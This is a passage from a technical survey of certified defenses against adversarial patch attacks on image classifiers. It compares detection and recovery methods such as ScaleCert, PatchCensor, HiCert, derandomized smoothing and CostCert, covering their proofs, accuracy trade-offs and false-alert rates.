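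Lowering the threshold further could have helped only to a limited extent, because the two accuracies converge as abstentions disappear, as they do with Minority Reports. On ImageNet, they would have met somewhere between 45.4% and 56.1%.

On CIFAR-10, false alerts were the bigger problem. Certified accuracy at τ = 0.5 is only 1.7 points below clean accuracy, but clean accuracy has dropped to 78.0%. The large windows are probably part of the reason. PatchGuard slid 8×8 windows over the feature map of BagNet-17 and counted the images with at least one wrong masked prediction. These made up 29.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 14.6% misclassified without masking, and 8.5% of ImageNette images, compared with 4.1%.

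On CIFAR-10, Minority Reports at its low setting scored about one point higher on both measures. Its 7×7 pixel masks hide less than 5% of the image. So feature masks were no more accurate than pixel masks where both were practical, and their advantage was that they needed much less computation.

### ScaleCert: searching the early layers

In *ScaleCert* (2021), Husheng Han, Kaidi Xu and colleagues tried to avoid small receptive fields. They kept ResNet-50 as the base model and looked for traces of the patch in layers close to the input, where each position in the feature map still depends on few pixels.

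For 10,000 ImageNet images, Han's team located the 200 positions in the first layer with the strongest activations, meaning the largest outputs. These positions formed a single cluster in about 75% of the patched images, and one or two clusters in 99%. Clean images usually had more. The team explains that a patch has to control the label from a very small area, so its effect fades in later layers unless it produces strong signals from the start. When they trained patches to keep the early activations low, the attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.9%, while the correct detection rate fell only from 99.8% to 82.1%.

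This finding motivated the design, but the certificate does not rely on it. For each image, ScaleCert works as follows:

1. Keep only the strongest activations in the first layer, between 10% and 20% of the positions, and discard the rest.
2. Trace which pixels feed the remaining positions. These pixels form the search region.
3. Slide a mask over the image that is two pixels wider than the patch. Skip every mask that doesn't touch the search region, because hiding those pixels would not change the label.
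4. Run the network once for each remaining mask. Raise an alert if a block of neighbouring masks agrees on a label that differs from the full prediction, or if the most common label among the masked predictions differs from it.

An image is certified if every mask in step 4 gives the true label. The argument is similar to the one for Minority Reports. When a mask hides the patch, the network receives the same input as it would for the clean image with the same mask, so it selects the same activations.

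Skipping masks saves time and reduces stray errors that could prevent an image from being certified. To save more time, Han's team merged masks that overlapped heavily. Against a 32×32 patch, this left as few as 25 masks of 77×77 pixels, which took 219 milliseconds on a V100 graphics card. They estimate that Minority Reports, with a mask at every pixel position, would take about 49 seconds.

Merging also seems to weaken the proof. The search region determines which masks get merged, and a patch can change that region. The defense may then use merged masks that the developer never checked on the clean image. The proof as written covers only the original masks.

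On ImageNet, ScaleCert certified many more images than PatchGuard++, but against a 2% patch it certified fewer for detection than Xiang and colleagues had certified for recovery earlier that year. The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy for detection. The PatchGuard++ figures come from Han's team.

| Patch size | ScaleCert, clean | ScaleCert, certified | PatchGuard++, clean | PatchGuard++, certified |
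|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| 2% | 58.5% | 55.4% | 61.6% | 33.9% |
| 3% | 56.4% | 52.8% | 61.5% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 61.4% | 25.3% |
| 8% | 50.6% | 42.7% | 61.5% | 22.2% |

The comparison overstates the lead somewhat, because PatchGuard++ runs here at a threshold that favours clean accuracy. At τ = 0.3, Xiang and Mittal had reported 45.4% certified accuracy against a 2% patch, with 56.1% clean accuracy. ScaleCert is still better on both measures, but its lead in certified accuracy is 10 points rather than 21.5. Its results also vary with the settings. With the first layer as the search layer, *ScaleCert* reports certified accuracies between 51.8% and 56.6% against a 2% patch. With the second layer, which comes right after a step that shrinks the feature map, certified accuracy drops to 42.4%.

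Overall, ScaleCert's clean accuracy is no higher than PatchGuard++'s, although ScaleCert's base model is much stronger. With its weak activations discarded, ResNet-50 labels 75.0% of clean images correctly at the setting for the 1% patch. The full defense reaches 62.8%, so it probably raises a false alert on about one in six of the images that its base model gets right.

The 60.4% is also a figure for detection, the weaker guarantee, so the objection that an attacker can force an alert every time applies to ScaleCert as well. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (2025) makes the related criticism that certified detectors have to fall back on another procedure too often. Han's team also tried to recover the label by covering the area where the alert located the patch. On 10,000 images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, patches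 occupying 5% of the image cut accuracy to 14.0%, and covering the suspected area raised it to 85.8%. They tested this recovery against one kind of attack and did not prove that it works.

### What small receptive fields cost

No defense can certify more images than its base model labels correctly, and small receptive fields lower that limit even before any masking. The following accuracies are for clean images without a defense. The BagNet-33 figure for ImageNet comes from Huang and colleagues, and the others come from the PatchGuard team.

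| Network | Receptive field | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 483×483 | 76.1% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | 63.0% | 97.2% | 91.3% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 56.5% | 95.9% | 85.4% |
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 | not given | 92.5% | 76.4% |

On ImageNet, switching from ResNet-50 to BagNet-33 lowers clean accuracy by 13.1 points. False alerts from PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5 lower it by another 2.1 points, so most of the loss comes from the change of network. On ImageNette, a much easier dataset, the switch lowers clean accuracy by only 2.4 points, which helps explain why PatchGuard++ did so well there.

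BagNet loses accuracy because it adds up evidence from small areas without relating them to each other. A 33×33 square may show fur or part of a wheel, but not the shape of the whole animal or vehicle. Huang and colleagues looked at CIFAR-10 images that two recovery defenses with small receptive fields, PatchGuard and one other, labelled correctly but could not certify. The leading labels were often dog and cat, car and truck, or frog and bird, which even people find hard to tell apart when they see only a small piece of the picture.

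A larger receptive field would restore some of this information but require a larger window. With 65×65 fields and the same stride, the formula gives w = 12 for a 32×32 patch on a 20×20-cell map, so each mask would hide 36% of the map. Smaller fields allow a smaller window but capture less information. With PatchGuard's recovery rule on ImageNette and a 2% patch, going from BagNet-33 to BagNet-17 raised certified accuracy for recovery from 86.0% to 86.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 95.0%. With BagNet-9, certified accuracy fell to 82.8% and clean accuracy to 91.8%.

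Pixel masks avoid this dilemma because they work with any network. Huang and colleagues adapted Minority Reports to ResNet-50 by moving the mask in steps of 16 pixels, and certified detection for 56.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchGuard++ had reached 45.4% at most. But Huang's mask fits in 12 × 12 positions, so the network had to run 144 times per image.

Much of the later progress came from vision transformers rather than from the better networks with small receptive fields hoped for in *PatchGuard*. *ViP* (2022), for example, used vision transformers to improve certified detection on ImageNet by up to about 16% over the best earlier result. Attention combines information from the whole image in every layer, so a patch can influence all of the final features. Detectors built on these models therefore have to exclude the masked blocks from the start and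 repeat most of the computation for each mask.

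## When to raise an alert: agreement rules, confidence thresholds and false alerts

A vision transformer can leave out part of an image more easily than a convolutional network, because it works on a collection of blocks and can skip some of them. For a convolutional network, the defender usually paints the region grey, and every layer then processes the grey square like any other content. PatchCensor, by Huang and colleagues, and *ViP* use the transformer's ability to skip blocks to return to masking the input instead of the feature map. They raise an alert at any disagreement, regardless of confidence, which is a simpler rule than those of Minority Reports and PatchGuard++.

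### Agreement among all masked predictions

Huang (2023), in *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach*, explains how PatchCensor chooses its masks. The base model cuts a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of blocks, each 16×16 pixels. A 32×32 patch can touch up to three blocks across and three down, so each mask hides 3×3 blocks. The mask moves one block at a time and fits in 12 × 12 = 144 positions. PatchCensor stops the transformer from attending to the hidden blocks, while *ViP* removes them from the input.

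PatchCensor returns the full prediction if all masked predictions match it, and otherwise raises an alert. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues still present this as the standard rule for detection with masks. A clean image is certified if every masked prediction gives the true label. The proof is the same as for PatchGuard++, but without the confidence threshold.

Certificates and alerts now depend on the same condition. If the base model labels a clean image correctly, the image either has a certificate or raises a false alert, never both. Certified accuracy therefore equals alert-free clean accuracy, and false alerts account for the whole gap between certified accuracy and the base model's accuracy. We can use this gap to calculate false alert ratios that the papers do not list. The table gives them for ImageNet and a 32×32 patch.

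| Detector and base model | Clean accuracy, ignoring alerts | Certified accuracy (detection) | False alert ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCensor, ViT | 81.8% | 67.2% | 18% |
| PatchCensor, ViT trained further on covered images | 82.7% | 69.4% | 16% |
| ViP, DeiT | 81.9% | 71.4% | 13% |
| ViP, MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% | 11% |

The three base models have essentially the same architecture but differ in training. DeiT's training alters the images more heavily, for example by cropping and recolouring them. MAE, the masked autoencoder, first learns to reconstruct images with most blocks missing, then learns to classify. ViT and DeiT are equally accurate on complete images, but DeiT's certified accuracy is 4.2 points higher, so accuracy on complete images is a poor guide to how well a model classifies masked ones.

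Huang's comparison with the ResNet-50 version of Minority Reports supports the same conclusion. Without training on covered images, ResNet-50 labelled 80.6% of complete ImageNet images correctly, only 1.2 points less than the transformer, but certified 56.0%, which is 11.2 points less. On CIFAR-10 with a 2% patch, ResNet-50 certified 68.5% of images and the transformer certified 90.1%. Further training on covered images narrowed the gap, with ResNet-50 reaching 86.8% and the transformer 92.8%.

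Transformers do much worse when the object fills the picture. On the GTSRB road signs, PatchCensor's base model was 97.4% accurate, but without further training only 40.9% of the images had certificates. The detector therefore raised a false alert on 58% of the signs that the base model labelled correctly. Huang suggests that nearly every mask hides part of the sign. Training on covered signs raised the certified share to 70.3% and cut the false alert ratio to 28%. (Huang's summary table lists 83.7% instead of 70.3%. Zhou and colleagues found the same conflict in another version of the work and used the lower figure.)

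*ViP* also tries masks that span the full height of the image. A band three blocks wide has only 12 positions, but it hides 21% of the image, and certified accuracy with MAE falls from 74.6% to 70.6%. For slightly smaller patches, the bands cut the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds.

A further variant proves detection against two patches at once. It treats opposite edges of the image as joined, so a mask that runs off the right edge continues from the left. The image is 14 blocks wide and 14 high, so two patches start at most 7 blocks apart along each axis, measured the shorter way round. If each patch touches 3×3 blocks, a mask of 7 + 3 = 10 blocks per side can cover both. This mask removes 100 of the 196 blocks, but 33.3% of ImageNet images still had certificates with MAE, compared with 12.5% with ViT.

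### Wrong labels or changed labels

PatchCensor and ViP promise something slightly different from the earlier detectors. Let f(x) be the base model's label for the clean image and y the true label. For every patched image x′ in A(x), a detector can promise one of the following:

- Wrong-label detection: if f(x′) ≠ y, the detector raises an alert.
- Changed-label detection: if f(x′) ≠ f(x), the detector raises an alert.

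The two promises are identical if the base model labels the clean image correctly, but they differ if it doesn't. Suppose the base model labels a clean stop sign "give way", and every masked prediction is also "give way". No patch can change that label without an alert, so the image has a certificate for changed labels. It cannot have a certificate for wrong labels, because the attacker may leave every pixel unchanged. The clean image therefore belongs to A(x), and it already has a wrong label and no alert.

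In Huang's ImageNet test without further training, 73.5% of clean images raised no alert. The predicted label was correct for 91.4% of those, while the rest, 6.3% of all clean images, had unanimous predictions for a wrong label. PatchCensor's guarantee covers these images too, so it corresponds to what McCoyd's team called "certified safe".

Zhou and colleagues argue that changed-label detection assumes too weak an attacker, since an attacker may know the true label and be content to preserve an existing mistake. In their example, the base model mistakes a cliff warning sign for a sign lifting the speed limit, but some masked predictions disagree, so the clean sign raises an alert. An attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and removes only the disagreement. A changed-label detector is not guaranteed to detect this patch, because the label did not change.

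The main argument for changed-label detection is that it separates the effects of an attack from the base model's ordinary errors. A developer can also check it without knowing the true label. But an operator who acts on the label presumably cares whether it is right, so the wrong-label promise seems more useful. However, that promise is very hard to keep for images that the base model gets wrong. One-mask agreement would require every masked prediction to be correct even though the prediction on the full image is wrong. For the base model that Zhou's team used, this was true of 1 of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images.

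The choice makes no difference to certified accuracy, which counts only images with a correct label.

### A turtle that passes without an alert

Huang found that one-mask agreement fails on an ImageNet photograph of a mud turtle. On the clean image, 69 of the 122 predictions were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin", a similar animal. The base model's answer was correct, but the detector raised an alert and the image had no certificate. After an attack, all 122 predictions were "terrapin", and the detector returned that label without an alert.

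At least one mask covered the patch completely, so the prediction under that mask must have been "terrapin" on the clean image as well. The attacker only had to put the patch where the base model would make this mistake anyway once the area was masked, and then make all the other predictions match.

A detector that uses only labels cannot do anything about this. Its evidence is 122 votes for "terrapin", which a clean photograph of a terrapin might also produce. To catch the patched turtle, it would have to alert on unanimous predictions. Zhou and colleagues point out that it would then alert on every image, since it already alerts on every disagreement. A better detector needs information about the masked predictions beyond their labels.

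### HiCert: suspicion of weak agreement

HiCert, the detector that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the base model's confidence. When masking a clean image makes the model predict the wrong label, its confidence is often low. Zhou's team looked at all ImageNet images with at least one wrong masked prediction. In 39.9% of them, every wrong masked prediction had confidence below 0.5, and in 79.8% every one was below 0.8. If an attacker puts a patch under such a mask, the confidence stays low because the covered patch can't affect that prediction.

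For an image z, let f(z) be the full prediction, f(z_M) the masked prediction under mask M, and conf(z_M) its confidence. HiCert has two functions:

- **Alert.** Raise an alert on an incoming image z if, for at least one mask M, either f(z_M) ≠ f(z), or f(z_M) = f(z) and conf(z_M) < τ.
- **Certificate.** Certify a clean image x with true label y if every mask M with f(x_M) ≠ y has conf(x_M) < τ.

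The theorem is that if x has a certificate, every patched version x′ with f(x′) ≠ y raises an alert. The proof follows the one mask that matters:

1. Choose a mask M that hides the whole patch. The masked images are then identical, so f(x′_M) = f(x_M), with the same confidence.
2. Suppose this prediction is y. The full prediction f(x′) is not y, so the two disagree and HiCert raises an alert.
3. Suppose instead that it is some wrong label c. Because x has a certificate, the confidence is below τ.
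4. If c differs from f(x′), the disagreement causes an alert. If c equals f(x′), the prediction agrees with a confidence below τ, which also causes an alert.

Step 4 is new and handles the mud turtle case. If the base model mistakenly predicts "terrapin" under the critical mask with confidence below τ, the attacker cannot hide the mistake by making every other prediction "terrapin" too.

The certificate does not depend on f(x), so HiCert can also certify images that the base model gets wrong. If every masked prediction is correct, the condition holds automatically, so HiCert certifies every image that one-mask agreement certifies. With τ = 0, the two detectors are the same.

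PatchGuard++ ignores disagreeing predictions whose confidence is below a threshold, to avoid false alerts. HiCert counts every disagreement and also raises an alert when an agreeing prediction has low confidence. This certifies more images but causes more false alerts.

### Four kinds of clean image

The earlier example of two stop signs can show where the detectors differ. Suppose the base model labels four clean stop signs correctly, and τ is 0.5 for both PatchGuard++ and HiCert. The last column gives the share of all ImageNet images that behave like each sign in the test described below.

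| Masked predictions on the clean sign | One-mask agreement | PatchGuard++ | HiCert | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "stop", all confident | certificate | certificate | certificate | 61.4% |
| All "stop", one with low confidence | certificate | neither | certificate and alert | 7.9% |
| One "speed limit 80" with low confidence | alert | neither | certificate and alert | 8.6% |
| One "speed limit 80" with high confidence | alert | alert | alert | 4.6% |

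The shares are calculated from a table where Zhou and colleagues sort the clean images into eight cases, according to whether the label is correct, whether there is an alert and whether there is a certificate. PatchGuard++ certifies only the first group, 61.4% of all images, and raises false alerts only on the last, 4.6%. One-mask agreement certifies the first two groups, 69.3% together, so the second is 7.9%. The base model labels 82.5% of the images correctly, and subtracting the other three groups leaves 8.6% for the third.

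HiCert makes the second group worse off. These images already had certificates under one-mask agreement and raised no alerts, but now they raise false alerts and gain nothing. HiCert helps the third group, whose images raised false alerts before and still do, but now also have certificates.

HiCert cannot avoid raising alerts on clean images in the second group. Suppose an attacker patches a stop sign from the third group in the area covered by the mask that gives a low-confidence "speed limit 80". The patch turns every other prediction into a high-confidence "speed limit 80", so all the predictions agree but one has low confidence. A clean speed limit sign from the second group produces the same pattern, so HiCert cannot alert on the attacked sign without also alerting on the clean one.

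At a staffed checkpoint, a certificate is useful even for an image that already raises an alert. Without one, a patch might suppress the alert and let the object pass with a harmless label. Zhou and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph of a revolver that the other detectors left open to this kind of attack. With a HiCert certificate, a patch of the stated size can suppress the alert only if the revolver gets its correct label.

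### Mirror images

Zhou and colleagues compared the three rules on ImageNet against a 32×32 patch, using MAE as the base model for all three. PatchGuard++ scores much higher here than in its original test with BagNet because the two tests share only the alert rule. All three detectors used 36 masks per image, in a six-by-six grid. To hide a 32-pixel patch in all 193 positions along each side, each mask must be at least 64 pixels wide, so it hides about 8% of the image.

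Certified accuracy in the table is for detection, and alert-free clean accuracy is calculated from the eight-case table. One-mask agreement reaches 69.3% on both measures, with a false alert ratio of 16.0%.

| τ | PatchGuard++, alert-free clean | PatchGuard++, certified | PatchGuard++, false alert ratio | HiCert, alert-free clean | HiCert, certified | HiCert, false alert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
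| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 3.1% | 57.0% | 80.0% | 30.9% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 1.5% | 51.5% | 81.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 82.4% | 83.4% |

At every threshold, the two detectors have the same pair of accuracies in reverse order. This is no accident. Take any clean image that the base model labels correctly:

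- PatchGuard++ stays silent if there is no confident wrong masked prediction. That is also HiCert's condition for a certificate.
- PatchGuard++ certifies the image if all masked predictions are correct and confident. That is also HiCert's condition for staying silent.

The swap must therefore hold for any base model and any set of masks, except on the occasional image with a confidence of exactly τ. Neither detector is better on both measures. One-mask agreement falls between them, and the threshold sets how far each detector departs from it.

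Moving from one-mask agreement to HiCert with τ = 0.5 lowers alert-free clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raises certified accuracy by a similar amount, 8.6 points. Raising τ further loses more clean accuracy and gains less certified accuracy. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 loses another 19.0 points and gains 4.1, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 loses 28.7 and gains 0.4. Zhou and colleagues recommend a threshold such as 0.8 for safety-critical uses and a lower one where false alerts matter more. On these figures, 0.8 makes sense only if a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary alert.

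The same threshold also affects base models differently. At τ = 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy with MAE is 0.5 points below the base model's accuracy. With an ordinary ViT, it is 70.1%, which is 11.6 points below the base model's clean accuracy of 81.7%. Evidently, more of ViT's mistakes on masked images have high confidence. A developer would have to choose τ separately for each model.

### The detector that always alerts

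With τ = 1, HiCert certifies every image and raises an alert on every image. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet would be 82.5%, which is the accuracy of the base model and the highest value possible. This would exceed the certified accuracy of every detector in the table, but the false alert ratio would be 100% and the alert-free clean accuracy would be zero.

The earlier detectors could not score well in this way, because their certified accuracy never exceeds their alert-free clean accuracy. HiCert's certified accuracy can exceed it, so it should be reported with an alert rate. Zhou and colleagues report both, but one of the main results they present is a gap of 0.1 points between HiCert's clean and certified accuracy, compared with 9.1 for ViP. They obtained that gap with τ = 0.9, where five out of six correctly labelled images raise a false alert.

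Some earlier papers instead counted only the images with a correct label, a certificate and no alert. By this measure, HiCert reaches 61.4% at τ = 0.5 and 42.4% at τ = 0.8, the same as PatchGuard++, and one-mask agreement scores highest, at 69.3%. This measure is probably the most relevant one for a system that has to run unattended most of the time.

It leaves out HiCert's effect on the 17.5% of ImageNet images that the base model gets wrong. One-mask agreement lets 37.9% of these images through without an alert, and PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5 lets through 80.3%. HiCert lets through 21.3% at τ = 0.5 and 6.1% at τ = 0.8. At τ = 0.8 it also certifies about two thirds of them, which one-mask agreement can hardly ever do. Of the clean images that pass without an alert at that setting, HiCert labels 97.5% correctly, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement. But only 43.5% of clean images pass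 without an alert, compared with 75.9% for one-mask agreement.

Zhou and colleagues defend the extra alerts by comparing them to earthquake warnings and maintenance stops in nuclear plants, where people accept many interruptions for safety. They also suggest taking several photographs in quick succession, because similar images often differ in whether they raise an alert. This might help with clean objects, but if the operator accepts an object as soon as one photograph passes, an attacker also gets several chances.

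Harder attacks also affect HiCert's false alert ratio more than its certified accuracy. In a test on 5,000 images with a total patch area of 1%, certified accuracy was 82.0% for one square patch, 81.1% for one rectangle of any shape and 80.2% for two squares. The false alert ratios were 47.1%, 55.6% and 61.2%, respectively.

Cutting the number of masks from 36 to four reduced HiCert's time per image from 155 milliseconds to 20. The share of images with certificates hardly changed, and the false alert ratio rose by only about 5%. Each of the four masks has to be at least 128 pixels wide and so hides about a third of the image. MAE probably tolerates such large masks largely because it was trained on images with missing blocks.

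### A test with real attacks

To test the detectors in practice, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each of three datasets, ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The attack used the gradients of the base model and ignored the detectors. For each image, it started from 80 random patches and improved each one over 150 steps. After every step, the team checked whether the patched image had a wrong label and no alert. A detector failed on an image if this happened for any of the 12,000 patched versions.

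In one ImageNet comparison, HiCert with τ = 0.8 defended 94% of the images, and one-mask agreement defended 67.2%. PatchGuard++ defended at most 49.4% at the same threshold.

The 94% needs the same caution as certified accuracy, because a detector that always raises an alert would have scored 100%. At this threshold, HiCert raises an alert on more than half of all clean images, so many of its successes may be on images where it would have raised an alert without any patch.

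The result for one-mask agreement is more informative. With the 32-pixel patch, the attack succeeded on almost all ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images that lacked a certificate, although it did not try to make the masked predictions agree. Certified accuracy is therefore a fairly close estimate of real protection for one-mask agreement on ImageNet, and McCoyd's team seems to have been wrong, in this case, to suspect that many uncertified images are safe. On GTSRB, the attack succeeded on just over a quarter of the uncertified images. An attacker who designed the patch to fool the detector as well could presumably raise that share.

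### Images that stay hard

Even at τ = 0.9, HiCert cannot certify some images because a mask makes the base model predict a wrong label with very high confidence. Zhou and colleagues inspected these images by hand and found two main kinds.

In the first, the mask hides the detail that defines the object. A photograph of a combination lock loses its certificate when a mask covers the dial, because the base model then predicts "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95, which is sensible given what remains visible. Zhou's team notes that the mask is larger than the patch, so some of the hidden pixels are still original, and a future method might use them. This would help only if the patch is too small to cover the dial. Otherwise, an attacker could make the lock look like a real padlock, and a detector that raised an alert on the result would also have to raise one on the real padlock.

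The second kind shows two objects. One image has the label "flagpole" but also contains a church. When a mask covers the flag, the base model predicts "church" with a confidence of 0.96. The difficulty comes from the task, which allows only one label per image. The masked prediction is wrong only because the dataset labels the flagpole instead of the church.

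## Predicting correctly under attack: voting and double masking

A detector can stop as soon as two masked predictions disagree, but a recovery defense must choose which prediction to trust, even though the attacker may control most of them. The two main methods are voting and double masking. In voting, the model classifies many small pieces of the image, and the patch can reach only a limited number of them. In double masking, the model classifies the image with most of it visible each time, and the defense applies a second mask to check whether the first one removed the patch.

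### Voting on strips

In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a voting defense called derandomized smoothing. It blanks out everything in the image except one vertical strip, classifies the result, and repeats this for every position of the strip. Each strip's label counts as one vote, and the defense outputs the label with the most votes. A strip that runs off the right edge wraps around to the left edge, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips.

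The number of strips that a patch can touch follows from the same count as for receptive fields. A patch m pixels wide touches at most

Δ = m + b − 1

strips of width b. Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used strips 19 pixels wide on ImageNet, so a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of the 224.

Let n(c) be the number of votes for label c on the clean image. In the worst case, all Δ strips that the patch touches had voted for the true label y, and the attacker turns every one of them into a vote for the runner-up. The true label loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. The image therefore has a recovery certificate if

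n(y) > n(c) + 2Δ for every other label c.

If the lead is exactly 2Δ, the attacker can force a tie, and the answer then depends on how the defense breaks ties. Requiring a lead strictly greater than 2Δ removes this dependence by counting a tie as a loss.

Here are two hypothetical stop signs, with Δ = 50:

| | "stop" | "give way" | Other labels | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A, clean | 150 | 45 | 29 | 105 |
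| Sign A, worst attack | 100 | 95 | 29 | 5 |
| Sign B, clean | 145 | 45 | 34 | 100 |
| Sign B, worst attack | 95 | 95 | 34 | 0 |

Sign A has a certificate because its lead is greater than 100. Sign B just misses.

This condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the 50 strips that a patch touches rarely all voted for the true label. Several defenses therefore check each patch position separately. They compare the true label's votes from untouched strips with the most votes a rival could get, which is its own votes from untouched strips plus one from every touched strip. Suppose that, wherever the patch goes on sign B, at least one of the 50 strips it touches had voted for something other than "stop". Then "stop" keeps at least 145 − 49 = 96 votes and "give way" can reach at most 45 + 50 = 95, so sign B gets a certificate after all.

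### Why strips lower clean accuracy

Voting has improved a lot since 2020, mainly through better base models. The table shows results on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. The last two rows come from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), who checked each patch position separately in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*.

| Defense | Base model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (recovery) |
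|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing, original | ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| The same, with better training | ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Smoothed transformer, 19-pixel strips | ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Smoothed transformer, 37-pixel strips | ViT-B | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| 19-pixel strips, finer count | ViT-B | 70.3% | 41.0% |
| The same, with PatchGuard's masking | ViT-B | 68.9% | 43.5% |

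ViT-B, a standard-size vision transformer, labels 81.8% of clean images correctly without a defense. Voting on 19-pixel strips lowers this accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points.

As with BagNet, accuracy suffers because each vote is based on only part of the image, just 8.5% for a 19-pixel strip. Small objects are a particular problem. By the formula for Δ, an object 40 pixels wide appears at least partly in 58 strips. The other 166 show only background, but their votes count equally. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer when the useful information comes from a small region.

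Wider strips show more of the image, but a patch touches more of them. With 37-pixel strips, Δ rises from 50 to 68, so the winner must lead by more than 136 votes instead of 100. Certified accuracy still stayed at about 38%, presumably because the votes were more accurate, which offset the larger lead required. Clean accuracy rose by 3.9 points. On CIFAR-10, widening the strips led to a much steeper trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

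Classifying from narrow strips reduces accuracy more for traffic signs than for ImageNet photographs, because a strip of a speed limit sign often shows only part of one digit. On GTSRB with a 2.4% patch, Zhou and colleagues measured 73.0% clean accuracy and 30.1% certified accuracy for recovery. Huang's transformer, which took the whole sign as input, labelled 97.4% of clean images correctly.

Transformers work better with strips than convolutional networks do because they can skip the blank blocks, which is also why they work better with masks. Skipping blocks also saves time. Smoothing a batch of 1,024 images took 149.5 seconds with ResNet-50 and 31.5 seconds with ViT-B, which is a larger model.

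Using only every tenth strip cut this further to 3.2 seconds, with 68.3% clean and 36.9% certified accuracy. With that setting, certified accuracy was the same for 1% and 2% patches, probably because of rounding. A 23-pixel patch touches up to 41 strip positions and a 32-pixel patch up to 50, but when only every tenth position is used, either patch touches at most five strips.

### PatchGuard's robust masking

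PatchGuard works on BagNet's feature map, where a patch can affect only one block of cells but can give those cells enormous scores. The paper calls a cell's score for a label evidence. PatchGuard's rule, robust masking, treats each label separately:

1. Set all negative evidence for the label to zero.
2. Slide a window the size of the largest affected block over the map, find the position with the most evidence for the label, and remove the cells inside it.
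3. Add up the remaining evidence.

The defense returns the label with the highest remaining sum. Xiang and Mittal describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, because large values end up in the window that the defense removes and small values are too small to change the label.

Suppose the patch affects the cells in window w. For any wrong label, let t be the evidence outside w, which the attacker can't change, and e the evidence inside w, which the attacker can choose. The defense removes the window with the most evidence for that label, so the amount removed, e′, is at least e. This leaves t + e − e′, which is at most t. The attacker therefore can't raise any wrong label above the evidence it already had outside w.

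The true label can lose the evidence from two windows. The attacker can reduce the label's evidence inside w to zero, but no lower because of step 1, and the defense then removes another window full of genuine evidence. The image is certified if, wherever the patch is, the true label's remaining evidence still exceeds t for every other label.

For example, suppose a map has a single row of nine cells and the window is three cells wide. Each cell gives 1 point to "stop" and 0.2 to "speed limit 80". The attacker's patch covers cells 4 to 6, wipes out their evidence for "stop" and gives "speed limit 80" 50 points in each. Adding the points would give 151.2 to "speed limit 80" and 6 to "stop". Robust masking removes the 150 suspicious points, leaving 1.2 for "speed limit 80". It also removes three of the six cells that still support "stop", leaving 3, so the prediction is correctly "stop". If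 the attacker puts only 0.2 in each cell to be inconspicuous, "speed limit 80" still ends up with 1.2.

The defense removes genuine evidence from clean images too, so it loses some clean accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues applied the rule to a transformer's votes, certified accuracy rose by 2.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.4. A more serious drawback is that the prediction rule depends on the window size. Salman and colleagues point out that a PatchGuard model has no guarantee against patches even slightly larger than it was set up for. Plain voting uses the patch size only when computing certificates, so a developer can check the same votes against any size.

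### Certificates for the top k labels

Some systems show several answers, such as shopping apps that match a photograph to products or apps that identify medicinal herbs. For these, it may be enough to prove that the true label stays among the k labels with the most votes, whatever the patch does. PatchGuard could already prove this, but it compared the true label with each rival separately and assumed each time that the rival received all the votes the patch controls. With 1,000 classes, this amounts to assuming that the attacker controls 999Δ votes, when the real number is at most Δ.

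CostCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in July 2025, counts each of the attacker's votes only once. For each patch position, it discards the votes of all strips that the patch touches. Then it computes the fewest votes the attacker would need to bring any k rival labels level with the true label. If this number is greater than Δ at every position, the true label must stay in the top k. Ties again count against the true label.

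Suppose a patch position leaves 174 votes unaffected, 80 for "stop", 50 for "give way" and 44 for "no entry", and the attacker controls the other 50. The old method compares "stop" with one rival at a time. Because "give way" could reach 100 and "no entry" 94, it can only prove that "stop" stays in the top three. But lifting both rivals to 80 would take 30 + 36 = 66 votes, and the attacker has only 50, so "stop" stays in the top two.

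For k = 1, this gives the same result as the separate comparisons, the 41.0% in the table. For k = 5, it certified 66.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 52.1% for separate comparisons and 62.2% with PatchGuard's masking added. Without an attack, the true label was among the top five for 87.7% of images.

The difference is greatest for large patches. A 96-pixel patch touches up to 114 of the 224 strips, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that the correct label stays first. On 2,365 ImageNet images, all 224 strips gave the correct label. An attacker could cut that label to 110 votes and give the other 114 to one rival, but two rivals would need 220 votes to match it. CostCert therefore proves that the correct label stays in the top two for all of these images. The older methods count the 114 votes separately for each of the 999 other labels, so they can only prove that the correct label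 stays in the top 1,000.

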